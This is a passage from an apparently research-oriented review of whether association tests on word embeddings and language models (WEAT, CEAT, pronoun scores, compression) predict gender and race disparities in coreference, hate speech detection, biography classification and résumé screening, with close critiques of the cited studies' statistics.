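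The first application was coreference resolution, working out which words in a text refer to the same person. The test sentences came from WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences about 40 occupations introduced in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2018). In "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", "he" refers to the physician. A second version replaces "he" with "she", which still refers to the physician. A system that gets only the first version right is relying on the stereotype. Other sentences are easier because the grammar determines whom the pronoun refers to, as in "The secretary called the physician and told him about a new patient."

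Researchers usually score this task with F1, which combines precision (the share of the system's links that are correct) and recall (the share of correct links that the system finds, also called the true positive rate). On the harder sentences, a neural system that Zhao and colleagues tested had an F1 of 0.76 when the answer fitted the stereotype and 0.49 when it did not.

The second application was hate speech detection, which labels a tweet as hateful or harmless. A detector could wrongly flag a tweet such as "I hate missing my sister's birthday" because it contains a hostile word and a female one. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues compared the detector's precision and recall on English tweets about men and about women. In Spanish tweets, they tested for bias against women and against migrants.

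No correlation held across all these settings. Coreference came closest, with a moderate positive correlation for word2vec embeddings but none for fastText, which builds each word's vector partly from fragments of its spelling. In the English hate speech results, the recall gap tended to rise with WEAT when the researchers moved the vectors and to fall with it when they rebalanced the text, so there was no overall relationship. For gender bias in Spanish, they found no positive correlation in any setting.

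The Spanish experiment also showed that the choice of words can easily distort a test's results. In an existing translation of WEAT, nearly all the nouns for both science and art were grammatically feminine, such as *ciencia* and *novela*. Embeddings place words of the same grammatical gender closer together, so the test partly measured grammar. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues wrote new lists with masculine and feminine forms of each word.

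### Testing the stereotype that the task uses

Katô and Miyao raised a similar objection to the English lists. The standard WEAT tests for gender compare career with family, mathematics with the arts, and science with the arts, whereas WinoBias is about occupations. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had considered the two well matched because both involve careers. But the career list consists of words such as "executive", "salary" and "office", and an embedding could associate these with men without associating carpenters with men or hairdressers with women.

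Katô and Miyao rebuilt WEAT with words from each outcome test. For coreference, the targets were the stereotypically male and female jobs in WinoBias, and the attributes were "he" and "him" against "she" and "her". For hate speech, they chose words that were unusually common in tweets labelled hateful, such as "idiot", and in tweets labelled harmless, such as "thanks". They measured how strongly these words were associated with male and female words and, in a separate test, with words typical of white and African American users.

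The study used 45 versions of the embedding for each algorithm and set of word lists: the original, 20 trained on rebalanced text and 24 with moved vectors. The table gives the range, across both algorithms, of rank correlations between WEAT scores and the gaps in precision, recall and F1.

| Application and type of bias | Standard WEAT lists | Lists taken from the task |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference, gender | -0.22 to 0.11 | 0.83 to 0.91 |
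| Hate speech, gender | -0.25 to 0.24 | -0.14 to 0.33 |
| Hate speech, race | -0.17 to 0.08 | -0.23 to 0.24 |

With the new lists, the correlation for coreference went from almost none to very strong. However, Katô and Miyao also used these lists, with similar words added, to alter the embeddings. The embeddings behind the high correlations therefore differed mainly in how they related occupations to gender, which affects both WEAT and the coreference system. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of better test words from the effect of varying the relevant stereotype. It also doesn't show that the score could rank a few ordinary embeddings, which would differ in many other ways and probably vary less in how they relate occupations to gender.

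Katô and Miyao suggest that matching the words helped so little with hate speech because coreference and hate speech detection use words differently. A coreference system has to link "he" to either "physician" or "secretary", and the rebuilt WEAT measures how close those same words are. A hate speech label depends on the whole tweet, which can contain a hateful word without being hateful. Katô and Miyao did not test this hypothesis.

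Their figures may still show a weak link between association scores and errors. If an embedding places one group's words near hateful words, the detector should flag more tweets associated with that group. It would catch more hateful tweets but also flag more harmless ones, raising recall and lowering precision. With the rebuilt lists, all eight correlations for precision and recall had the predicted sign, but only one, the 0.33, was statistically significant. The eight results are not independent, because precision and recall tend to move in opposite directions.

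Even for coreference, when WEAT was zero, the system's F1 was still about 0.1 higher on stereotypical sentences than on the others. One possible reason is that WEAT compares averages. In *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings*, Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024) prove that the effect size can be zero while individual words remain associated with a gender. Suppose one group of jobs contains "carpenter", with an association score of +0.1, and "driver", with -0.1, while the other contains "nurse", with +0.1, and "librarian", with -0.1. Both groups average zero, so WEAT is zero, but a system could still make gendered errors about all four jobs. Schröder and colleagues conclude that WEAT can confirm a stereotype but can't prove that there is none.

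The other likely reason is the coreference system's training text. Zhao and colleagues found that over 80% of the people referred to by gendered pronouns in that text were male, and that mentions of men were more than twice as likely as mentions of women to include a job title. A system can learn from such patterns regardless of what its embedding contains.

Zhao and colleagues measured the effects of both the embeddings and the training text. Their neural system had a gap of 21.3 points on the harder sentences when names were replaced by neutral codes. Using embeddings repaired with Bolukbasi and colleagues' method reduced the gap to 7.9 points. Keeping the original embeddings but adding a copy of the training text with the genders swapped reduced it to 5.9. Combining the repaired embeddings with the added text reduced it to 1.1, which was not statistically significant. The embeddings affected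 the outcome in this case, but an auditor who examined only them would have missed a large part of the problem.

### Associations that survive a repair

Prost and colleagues found that the same debiasing method widened the average gap on biographies. Gonen and Goldberg (2019) showed in *Lipstick on a Pig* how much gender information the method leaves in the embeddings.

The repair hardly changes the distances between neutral words, so "nurse" still lies near "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". To measure what remained, Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 words that had leaned most towards "he" before the repair and the 500 that had leaned most towards "she", leaving out words that are gendered by definition, such as "mother". They used a program with no information about gender to sort the repaired vectors into two clusters. The clusters matched the original leanings of 92.5% of the words,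 compared with 99.9% before the repair.

They also trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly gendered words and tested it on 4,000 others. It identified the original gender leaning of 88.9% of them from the repaired vectors, compared with 98.3% from the original ones. A second method tries to confine gender to a single number in each vector during training. After that number was removed, accuracy was 96.5%. These experiments used the most strongly gendered words in the vocabulary, so the leanings of typical words would probably be harder to recover.

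Gonen and Goldberg consider closeness to "he" and "she" a minor concern. They worry more that a résumé classifier trained on biased past decisions will learn to favour men, using words that are associated with men but don't mention gender. They did not train such a classifier, but their results suggest why the repair could help with coreference and fail with biographies. In a WinoBias sentence, the system has to link a pronoun to an occupation, and the repair removes the association between the two. A biography or résumé contains many words that are slightly associated with one gender, and a classifier can learn from its labels to treat those words alike without comparing any of them with "she".

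A test of word embeddings can mislead if it measures only the direction that debiasing removes, because the score will improve whether or not the application does. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues therefore altered the embeddings in ways that changed which words lay near one another.

### Language models and a test based on a classifier

In *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022) tested whether the problem persists in models that compute vectors from context. They compared 19 language models, including versions of BERT and GPT-2, and asked whether the models with the most uneven association scores for gender, race and religion also had the most uneven outcomes. They measured associations with tests including CEAT, which applies WEAT to words in many different sentences. The outcomes were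 the tone of text that the models generated about different groups and errors in detecting toxic language.

Few of the correlations were significantly positive, and some were negative. Cao and colleagues then replaced CEAT's pleasant and unpleasant words with toxic and non-toxic words from a toxicity dataset. Of nine correlations with toxicity outcomes, eight rose and one stayed the same. The correlation with toxicity in generated text about gender rose from 0.21 to 0.91, but it covered only 12 models because the others were unsuited to generating text. Many of the correlations were still not significant. Katô and Miyao add that none of the models had been debiased, so the comparison may have covered too narrow a range of bias to reveal a relationship.

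Outcome measures can also be unreliable, which weakens any correlation with association scores, however good the association test. When Cao and colleagues raised the setting that controls how varied GPT-2's text is, the share of sentences classed as negative rose from 4.6% to 15.6%. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) reports that different association tests also give conflicting results, and recommends testing the decisions as well.

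In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) tested a model's representations by training a small classifier to predict gender from its vectors, rather than by comparing distances between words. They scored how easily the classifier learned. The score is called compression because the better the classifier predicts gender, the fewer bits are needed to record everyone's gender. A score around 1 means the vectors don't help the classifier predict gender.

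They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, for two tasks: coreference resolution, which they tested on WinoBias, and predicting occupations from the biographies that De-Arteaga and colleagues collected. Some of the training data was unaltered, and some had been changed to reduce gender bias. Across the resulting models, compression explained 82% of the variation in the F1 gap for coreference, and CEAT explained 25%. For the biographies, they measured how closely the gaps in true positive rate followed each occupation's share of women. Neither metric predicted this well, with compression explaining about 5% of the variation and CEAT about 4%.

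Compression has an advantage in this comparison, as Orgad and colleagues acknowledge, because they computed it on the task's own texts. The CEAT score came from first names and words about career and family in Reddit comments, so it had the same mismatch with the task that Katô and Miyao criticised in WEAT.

Compression was a better guide to what would happen if someone reused the model. In one condition, the researchers discarded biographies until each occupation had equal numbers of men and women. The correlation between the gaps and the share of women fell from 0.76 to 0.32, but compression hardly changed, so gender was still easy to read from the vectors. When they then retrained only the final layer, which turns the vector into a prediction, on the original biographies, the correlation rose back to 0.70. An employer who buys a model that passed a fairness test and trains a new final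 layer on its own past decisions could bring back a bias in the same way.

In another experiment, Orgad and colleagues left RoBERTa's vectors unchanged and trained only the final layer. With the original biographies, the correlation between the gaps and the share of women was 0.84, and the average gap was 11 points. With the balanced biographies, the correlation was 0.16, the average gap was just under 6 points, and accuracy was slightly higher. Both systems use the same representation, so any test of the representation must give them the same score, even though one system's average gap is nearly twice the other's.

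### From these tasks to screening

Coreference resolution, hate speech detection and predicting occupations from biographies all differ from screening. None of them involves choosing between applicants for a limited number of places or learning from past hiring decisions that may have been prejudiced.

A résumé also contains more relevant evidence than a WinoBias sentence, so a stereotype might matter less in hiring. WinoBias sentences are deliberately difficult, which leaves room for a stereotype to decide the answer. When Zhao and colleagues swapped the genders in ordinary text instead, their neural system's F1 hardly changed, from 66.4 to 65.9 on a scale of 100. But even a small shift is enough to deny an interview to an applicant close to the cut-off. The correlations in these studies, whether near 0.9 or near zero, therefore can't serve as estimates for hiring. Researchers have since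 studied the same question in current language models with selection decisions as the outcome, as in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026).

A test of hiring software still needs to match the decision the software makes. Developers continue to use word-association tests on such software. For example, *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (2026) audits embeddings for job recommendation by measuring associations between gender and professions in biographies. That test is reasonable for a system that suggests occupations to people, but poorly suited to one that chooses among accountants, since every candidate has the same profession. A matched test would start from the words that distinguish the accountants an employer shortlists from those it rejects, and from the cues to gender or race in their applications, such as first names, colleges and sports. Some of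 the standard WEAT lists for gender and race contain first names, but they contain no colleges or sports, and other WEAT words, such as "salary" and "algebra", would hardly separate one accountant from another.

Whether association scores track errors also depends on how the system decides. A program that ranks résumés by cosine similarity uses the same calculation as WEAT, with no trained layer between that calculation and the ranking. The nearest evidence comes from image search. Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025), in *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, studied models that place pictures and text in one space and retrieve whatever lies closest. In one experiment, they measured how much closer each photograph of a face was to 25 very positive words than to 25 very negative ones. They then retrieved the 500 words nearest to the photograph and averaged people's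 pleasantness ratings of those words. Across 114 analyses of this general kind, the association scores and the retrieval results had an average rank correlation of 0.83.

Much of that agreement follows from the design, because both figures depend on the same distances and both concern pleasantness. A ranking of résumés and an association score would also depend on the same distances, but they would concern the same associations only if the auditor tested the ones relevant to the job description. A classifier trained on whole résumés is more like the hate speech detector, because it combines hundreds of words and its training labels determine which of them count.

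## Changing a language model's stereotypes before it learns to classify biographies

If a classifier's training labels determine which words influence its decisions, changing the language model's stereotypes before fine-tuning should hardly affect those decisions. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested this by altering a language model in several ways, fine-tuning each version on the biographies that De-Arteaga and colleagues had collected from the web, and comparing the resulting gender gaps.

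Steed and colleagues test what they call the *bias transfer hypothesis*, the claim that stereotypes a model learns in pre-training carry over into its behaviour on a specific task after fine-tuning. This matters in practice because a few organisations train the models that many others fine-tune. The researchers explained when they presented the work that, if the hypothesis is true, a biased model would spread its stereotypes to every system built on it, but repairing that model could also prevent the harm in all of them. If the hypothesis is false, each employer or lender has to examine its own training data.

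### A score before fine-tuning and a ratio after it

The model was RoBERTa, which learned from 165 gigabytes of English text by predicting hidden words. One can therefore measure how strongly it expects a particular pronoun beside a particular job. Steed and colleagues used five sentence templates, such as "she is a nurse" and "she applied for the position of nurse", and computed a pronoun-ranking score *S* for each occupation *y*:

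$$S_y = \log\frac{p_{y,\text{she}}}{q_{y,\text{she}}} - \log\frac{p_{y,\text{he}}}{q_{y,\text{he}}}$$

Here *p* is the model's probability for the sentence with that pronoun, and *q* is the probability when a blank replaces the occupation. Dividing by *q* corrects for any general preference for one pronoun. Suppose the model gives "she" a probability of 0.2 with the blank and 0.6 with "nurse", and gives "he" 0.4 with the blank and 0.2 with "nurse". The word "nurse" triples the probability of "she" and halves that of "he", so the score is log 3 - log 0.5, or about 1.8. A score of zero means that the occupation does not shift the model towards either pronoun.

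After fine-tuning, they measured the outcome as the ratio *R* of the two true positive rates:

$$R_y = \frac{\text{TPR}_{y,\text{she}}}{\text{TPR}_{y,\text{he}}}$$

A ratio below 1 means that the classifier recognises women in the occupation less often than men. De-Arteaga and colleagues had measured the same disparity by subtracting one rate from the other. All the biographies had their names and pronouns removed, so the classifier could only respond to the remaining words.

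### Random weights, noise and an exaggerated repair

The table shows how closely each altered model resembled the unaltered one across the 28 occupations. If stereotypes carry over, a change that disrupts the scores should disrupt the ratios too.

| Change | Correlation of pronoun scores with the unaltered model's | Correlation of outcome ratios with the unaltered model's | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
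| None | 1 | 1 | 86.3% |
| No pre-training | -0.08 | 0.93 | 80.4% |
| Uniform noise | 0.90 | 0.67 | 82.1% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.29 | 0.90 | 78.6% |
| Gender directions subtracted 50 times over | 0.87 | 0.96 | – |
| Balanced biographies | – | 0.94 | – |

The most drastic change was to skip pre-training. Steed and colleagues started the model from random weights, so it learned the task from the biographies alone, and averaged the results over ten training runs. The pronoun scores were then unrelated to the original ones, but the outcome ratios followed almost the same pattern. Pre-training added about six points of accuracy but did not determine which occupations had the largest gaps. This agrees with De-Arteaga and colleagues' finding that a bag-of-words model produced a similar pattern of gaps with no pre-trained embedding.

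In two other conditions, the researchers kept the pre-trained model but added random numbers to its embedding matrix, the table that gives a vector for each word piece before the model processes the context. Gaussian noise scrambled the pronoun scores but barely changed the outcomes. Uniform noise preserved the pronoun scores better than any other change but altered the outcomes the most. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the scores drive the outcomes.

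Noise damages everything a model has learned, so they also tried a change aimed at gender. An existing algorithm, SentDebias, resembles Bolukbasi and colleagues' repair but can subtract several gender directions from each word's vector *h*:

$$\hat{h} = h - \gamma \sum_{j} \langle h, v_j \rangle\, v_j$$

The vectors *v* are the gender directions, and the standard repair sets the multiplier γ to 1. Steed and colleagues varied γ from -50, which exaggerates the gender component, to 50, which reverses it and makes it 49 times its original size. The repair reduced the pronoun scores as intended, but at every strength the classifier still recognised surgeons 1.3 times as often when their biographies had used "he" as when they had used "she". The ratio of the "she" rate to the "he" rate was therefore about 0.77, the same as in De-Arteaga and colleagues' bag-of-words classifier.

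The result for surgeons matters because a correlation can't show whether gaps have shrunk. The researchers' plots also show little change in the size of the ratios. The order of the occupations changed somewhat more than the table suggests, since the rank correlation is 0.74 for the model without pre-training and 0.77 for the extreme repair.

Another limitation is that SentDebias changed only the word vectors at the network's input. RoBERTa has 125 million weights, and its later layers, which SentDebias left unchanged, may also hold stereotypes. The result for random weights does not have this limitation, because no part of that model had been trained on any text before the biographies.

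*Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (2025) made a similar comparison with emergency department records, using one model with general pre-training and one trained only on the hospital data. The net gender difference in shifts towards a less severe rating was 1.12% for the pre-trained model and 1.00% for the other. For shifts towards a more severe rating, it was 1.01% and 0.37%. Pre-training may have increased the disparity in that direction, but the paper attributes most of the disparity to the clinical data.

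Changes made before fine-tuning may fade partly because fine-tuning rewrites the representation. In *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025) trained RoBERTa and two sizes of BERT to predict occupations from the same biographies. They used Orgad and colleagues' compression score to measure how easily gender could be read from each layer. Before fine-tuning, gender was easiest to read in the final layer. Afterwards the score had fallen sharply, in many cases below that of a network that started from random weights. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar suggest that much of the remaining bias arises in the new classification layer, which earlier changes could not affect. Some gender information must survive fine-tuning, though, because Orgad and colleagues brought the gaps back by retraining only that layer.

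### Why the stereotype score still predicts the outcome

In the unaltered model, the pronoun score and the outcome ratio correlate at 0.43 across occupations. The fine-tuned classifier tends to do relatively well on women in occupations that RoBERTa associates with "she". From this correlation alone, one could reasonably conclude that the stereotype carries over to the classifier.

Steed and colleagues instead propose a common cause, known as a confounder. Most nurses are women, and the way people write about nurses reflects this, both in the text that RoBERTa learned from and in the biographies used for fine-tuning. The earlier text produces the pronoun score, and the biographies produce the outcome ratio. The score and the ratio would then rise and fall together even if fine-tuning erased everything the model had previously learned about gender.

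To separate the two influences, the researchers fitted a regression that includes the share of women among the biographies for each occupation, *w*:

$$\log R_{m,y} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 S_{m,y,s} + \beta_2 w_y + f_s + c_m$$

The subscript *m* stands for the version of the model and *s* for the sentence template, and the terms *f* and *c* account for general differences between templates and between versions. The coefficient β₁ shows how the outcome varies with the stereotype score among occupations with the same share of women. If the hypothesis holds in its strong form, β₁ should be positive and larger than β₂.

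For the unaltered model, the pronoun score alone explained 3% of the variation in outcomes. This is less than a correlation of 0.43 would imply, probably because each template enters the regression separately and single templates are noisy. Adding the share of women raised the variation explained to 50%. It also changed the coefficient on the pronoun score from slightly positive to slightly negative, so among occupations with equal shares of women, those more strongly associated with "she" had slightly lower ratios.

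Across all the pre-trained versions, β₂ was 0.633. An occupation with ten percentage points more women in the data therefore has a log ratio 0.063 higher, or a ratio about 6.5% higher. Lowering the pronoun score by 0.3, roughly as much as the repair lowered it for nurses, goes with a 0.5% rise in the ratio.

The regression's standard errors are too small because it treats repeated data as independent. For the unaltered model it has 140 rows, but the outcome ratio doesn't depend on the template, so the same 28 ratios appear five times each. The negative sign on the pronoun score, in particular, deserves little weight. The experiments with altered models are better evidence against the hypothesis, because the researchers changed the stereotype themselves instead of comparing occupations that differ in many other ways.

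### Balancing the biographies

Balancing the genders in the fine-tuning data, as an employer could, barely changed the outcome ratios, even though the share of women seemed to explain the gaps in the regression. Steed and colleagues discarded biographies of the majority gender in each occupation before fine-tuning, in steps up to full balance. The new ratios had a correlation of 0.94 with the original ones.

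The share of women in an occupation predicts the gaps, but changing that share didn't remove them in this experiment. According to Steed and colleagues, this is because discarding biographies changes how many women appear in an occupation but not how the remaining texts describe them. For example, if female surgeons write more about teaching and male surgeons more about operations, a balanced sample still contains that difference.

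Orgad and colleagues used the same kind of model and the same source of biographies, but balancing their data more than halved the correlation between the gaps and the share of women. Such a drop is unlikely when the new ratios correlate at 0.94 with the old ones. The most likely reason for the difference is that Orgad and colleagues balanced biographies that still contained names and pronouns. Balancing makes "he" and "she" less useful as clues to an occupation, but Steed and colleagues had already removed those words, so balancing would have had less effect on their classifier. No one has tested this explanation by balancing biographies with and without names and pronouns in the same experiment.

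Pre-training did matter in Steed and colleagues' second task, labeling comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages as toxic or harmless. Classifiers often wrongly flag harmless comments that mention groups such as gay people. The researchers removed every comment containing any of 50 such terms from the fine-tuning data. With the pre-trained model, RoBERTa, the pattern of false alarms across the terms still correlated at 0.93 with the original pattern, compared with 0.09 without pre-training. RoBERTa had apparently learned from the web that some of these terms tend to appear in abuse, and it still used that association when the terms were absent from its fine-tuning data. However, the model without pre-training was also much less accurate before any comments were removed (67.4% against 94.3%), which makes the two correlations hard to compare.

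De-Arteaga and colleagues' network had responded to "she" in a similar way after training on text without pronouns. A screening system could do the same with any cue that appears too rarely in an employer's records for the model to learn its meaning during fine-tuning, such as the name of a small religious college. If the employer removed the few records containing that cue, the model would have only the association from pre-training. Steed and colleagues found no such effect in the biographies, but they did not remove cues from them one by one.

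### Mitigation that partly survives fine-tuning

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They asked whether a developer could reduce a model's bias once and then pass the model on to others, who would fine-tune it without taking precautions against bias.

The researchers split the biography data in half. On the first half, they trained RoBERTa to predict occupations and a second classifier to predict gender from RoBERTa's vectors. The training rewarded RoBERTa for making the second classifier fail, a method known as adversarial debiasing. They then replaced the layer that makes the predictions and fine-tuned the whole model on the second half without debiasing.

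The debiased model had an average gap in true positive rates of 12.0 points, compared with 13.8 for a model fine-tuned on the second half alone. A model that had also trained on the first half, but without debiasing, had a gap of 12.6. About two thirds of the improvement therefore came from the additional training, and only 0.6 points from the debiasing. Results varied by about 0.5 points between runs, and there were only three runs of each kind. Applying the same debiasing during the final fine-tuning reduced the gap much further, to 9.6 points, and lowered accuracy by less than half a point.

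The benefit was also unreliable when the task changed. Jin and colleagues took the model debiased on biographies and fine-tuned it for coreference resolution. On WinoBias, it scored 9.3 points higher on stereotypical sentences than on the others. The gap was 10.5 points for a model trained on biographies without debiasing and 8.0 points for one not trained on the biographies. Learning to predict occupations had made the model more stereotyped, and debiasing reversed only part of the increase.

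The paper's best results came from hate speech detection. When both halves came from the same collection of posts, a measure of how unevenly false alarms were distributed across groups dropped from 21.5 to 10.0, while ordinary training on the first half lowered it only to 17.7. Most of the paper's evidence comes from these results, and its evidence for occupation prediction is weak. A survey, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), still cites it for the claim that mitigation before fine-tuning is known to reduce the transfer of bias.

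The results for biographies are compatible with those of Steed and colleagues, who also regard the two papers as consistent. Jin and colleagues added a round of training on the same task, with gender labels, rather than altering what RoBERTa had learned in pre-training and leaving the rest of the training to the employer. They adjusted the whole network instead of only its word vectors. They also measured the average size of the gaps, which the correlations used by Steed and colleagues do not capture.

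### Prompted models

The disagreement with *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (Mackraz, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2024) is larger. They studied four text-generating models (two versions of Meta's Llama 3, Falcon and Mistral) and adapted them with a written instruction instead of fine-tuning.

Mackraz and colleagues tested each model twice on the WinoBias sentences, each of which mentions two occupations and a pronoun. In one test, they let the model continue the text and checked which occupation it linked to the pronoun. In the other, they asked a multiple-choice question with the two occupations and "Unknown" as the options, sometimes after three worked examples. For each occupation, they took how often the model chose it when the pronoun was male and subtracted how often it did so when the pronoun was female. Across 40 occupations, these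 differences correlated between the two tests at 0.94 or more in every model. The correlation stayed at 0.92 or above when they added an instruction to promote gender equality or to embrace misogyny.

Such agreement is much less surprising than it would be after fine-tuning, because both tests used the same sentences, measure and weights and differed only in format. Steed and colleagues compared results on short templates about pronouns with errors on whole biographies, and between the two measurements, training on hundreds of thousands of labelled examples had changed the weights. Mackraz and colleagues also didn't alter any model's stereotypes, so their correlation is open to the same doubt as the 0.43 in RoBERTa.

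Correlations were also high even when the amount of bias changed greatly. In the larger Llama model, the average difference between male and female pronouns fell from 22.0 points in the first test to 9.9 in the multiple-choice test, yet the correlation was 0.94. In the smaller Llama model, the difference fell from 27.7 to 7.3 points on sentences where grammar determines the answer, but rose slightly, from 46.0 to 48.7, on sentences where it does not. Stereotypes had the most influence where the text contained few other clues. Most biographies contain several clues to a person's occupation, which may be another reason Steed and colleagues found so little transfer.

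The models that Mackraz and colleagues call pre-trained had already been trained to follow instructions. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025), an extended version of the study, compares Mistral and Falcon with their versions from before this training. The biases correlated at 0.99 and 0.98 and became somewhat smaller, falling from 40.9 to 34.1 points in Mistral and from 30.9 to 29.5 in Falcon. The researchers make no claim about causes, but they show that a prompt can break the pattern. When they told the smaller Llama model that everyone in a stereotypically female occupation was a man and everyone in a stereotypically male one was a woman, the correlation became -0.62. With the same method, the correlation in Falcon was 0.87.

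Two other studies of text-generating models give conflicting evidence on how much later training matters. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) swapped the instruction data of two model families and measured 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement, not stereotypes about groups. Models with the same pre-training had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) followed the open model OLMo 3 through each stage of training after pre-training. The model was asked to write about a person with a given occupation and education, and at every stage it became more likely to assume the person was a woman. By the end it did so more often than US employment figures would justify, except in occupations that men heavily dominate. Later training can thus shift the overall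 level of a bias, which a correlation across occupations would not detect.

An and colleagues came closest to combining the two designs, since they used biographies but prompted models without fine-tuning them. Their correlations between the internal gender measure and outcomes, 0.61 and 0.76, are well below the 0.94 that Mackraz and colleagues found, which suggests that part of that agreement comes from using the same sentences and the same measure twice. An's correlations are also above the 0.43 in RoBERTa, as one would expect if fine-tuning weakens the link, but the models and measures differ too much for a firm comparison. To test whether the stereotype causes the disparity in a prompted model, researchers would have to change the stereotype and see whether the decisions change too, as others have since tried with credit and income data.

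## Ranking résumés by their similarity to a job description

In the experiments on biographies, the training labels could suppress a stereotype in the embeddings or produce a gender gap even when the embeddings contained no stereotype. An employer who ranks résumés by cosine similarity to the job description uses no labels, so no later training can correct a bias in the embeddings or add a new one.

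*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested this arrangement with three embedding models, E5-Mistral, GritLM and SFR-Embedding-Mistral. All three derive from Mistral-7B, an open language model that learned to predict the next word. Their developers then trained them to place a query close to the documents that answer it and far from unrelated ones. SFR-Embedding-Mistral is E5-Mistral with another round of this training.

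### From cosine scores to a chi-square test

The researchers took 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions from public collections and sorted them into nine occupations, including accountants, designers and secondary school teachers. They added a name to the top of each résumé. The surname was always Williams, which is about equally common among Black and white Americans. The first name came from one of four lists of 20, typical of Black women, Black men, white women and white men. They used another 40 white names only in a later check. The nine occupations contain 39,814 pairs of a résumé and a job description, so the 80 names produce about 3.2 million comparisons for each model.

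Before adding names, the researchers checked that the method finds relevant résumés. Résumés from the same occupation as the job description were on average 0.0437 higher in cosine similarity to it than résumés from other occupations. The method can therefore distinguish accountants' résumés from teachers', but this check doesn't show that it ranks better accountants higher. The data don't record who was qualified, so the study can compare selection rates but not true positive rates.

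For secondary school teaching, for example, the occupation with the fewest résumés, Wilson and Caliskan put each of 20 résumés under 80 names, half of them white and half Black, to make 1,600 documents. The model computed a vector for each document and for the job description, which was preceded by a short instruction to find suitable résumés. They averaged each document's cosine similarity to the job description over ten wordings of this instruction and selected the 160 documents with the highest averages, the top 10%.

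If names make no difference, about 80 of the selected documents should carry white names and 80 Black names. A chi-square test measures how far the observed counts *O* depart from these expected counts *E*:

$$\chi^2 = \sum \frac{(O - E)^2}{E}$$

Suppose the model selects 93 documents with white names and 67 with Black names. Each count is 13 away from 80, so the formula gives 169/80 + 169/80, or about 4.2. With two groups, independent draws would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time, so this result counts as significant. The selection rates would be 11.6% and 8.4%, a ratio of 0.72.

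### What "85.1% of cases" counts

Wilson and Caliskan ran one test for each pairing of model and occupation, or 27 tests per comparison. The table gives the share of tests with each result.

| Groups compared | First group favoured | Second group favoured | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White and Black names | 85.1% | 8.6% | 6.3% |
| Men's and women's names | 51.9% | 11.1% | 37.0% |
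| White men and white women | 18.5% | 25.9% | 55.6% |
| White women and Black women | 48.1% | 25.9% | 26.0% |
| Black women and Black men | 66.7% | 14.8% | 18.5% |
| White men and Black men | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The 85.1% figure is thus a share of tests and does not directly measure outcomes for applicants. Wilson and Caliskan (2025) blur this distinction in their summary for the Brookings Institution, *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, where they write that résumés with Black men's names were selected "0% of the time" compared with those of white men. This means that Black men had significantly fewer of the selected places in all 27 tests, which could happen even if they had 45% of those places. A reader could wrongly conclude that the models rejected every Black man.

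The figures for race also don't fit 27 tests, since no whole number of them comes to 8.6%. They are close to 69, 7 and 5 out of 81, which would be the total if the researchers had counted three cut-offs for each model and occupation.

The sizes of the gaps matter more to applicants than the number of significant tests. Wilson and Caliskan plot the differences in selection rates but don't state them in the text, and when the counts are large, even a small difference can be significant. Their description of one test per occupation suggests that they combined the selections for all 52 teaching advertisements, a total of 8,320 documents. A split of 4,250 to 4,070 would then be significant, although the selection rates would be 10.2% and 9.8%, a ratio of 0.96. For accountants, with over 100,000 selections, a ratio of 0.99 would be significant. The models may have produced much larger gaps, but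 readers can't tell from the number of significant tests whether any gap would fail the four-fifths rule.

The chi-square test also assumes that the selected documents are independent. In this design, all 8,320 come from 20 résumés and 80 names, so a single name that happens to suit teaching advertisements would be counted many times. *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* shows how misleading this can be. Its first analysis treated every pairing of a man's and a woman's biography as a separate observation, and found a difference of 0.0046 in average similarity between two models overwhelmingly significant. Dependence can also hide a gap. If the two best teaching résumés are far ahead of the rest, their 160 copies fill all the places, and the groups are perfectly balanced however the model treats names.

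The result for Black men is the hardest to attribute to chance, because it has the same direction in every occupation and every model. However, the 27 tests are not fully independent, because they use the same 40 names and the three models were derived from the same earlier model.

### Stereotypes, short résumés and rare names

The models' preferences did not follow stereotypes about who does which job, which would have favoured men for engineering posts and women for posts in human resources. In some tests the models favoured women's names, but only for marketing and sales management, miscellaneous sales, and engineering, where women hold 15% of US jobs. Wilson and Caliskan conclude that the models treat white and male names as a default across occupations. If so, a WEAT score for gender and occupations would measure the wrong association, although Wilson and Caliskan did not compute one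 for these models.

They also examined document length and name frequency, two features of the text that have nothing to do with stereotypes. Because a name is a tiny part of a résumé that averages 1,154 tokens (words or pieces of words), they repeated the tests with documents that contained only a name and a job title. Language models also often represent rare words less well than frequent ones, and the white names in the main tests were much more frequent in written text than the Black names. The researchers had chosen them that way to reflect the relative sizes of the two populations. To check the effect of frequency, they later replaced the white names with others about as frequent as the Black men's names.

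| Version of the race test | White names favoured | Black names favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Full résumés, main lists of names | 85.1% | 8.6% |
| Name and job title only | 62.9% | 33.3% |
| Full résumés, less frequent white names | 22.2% | 51.9% |

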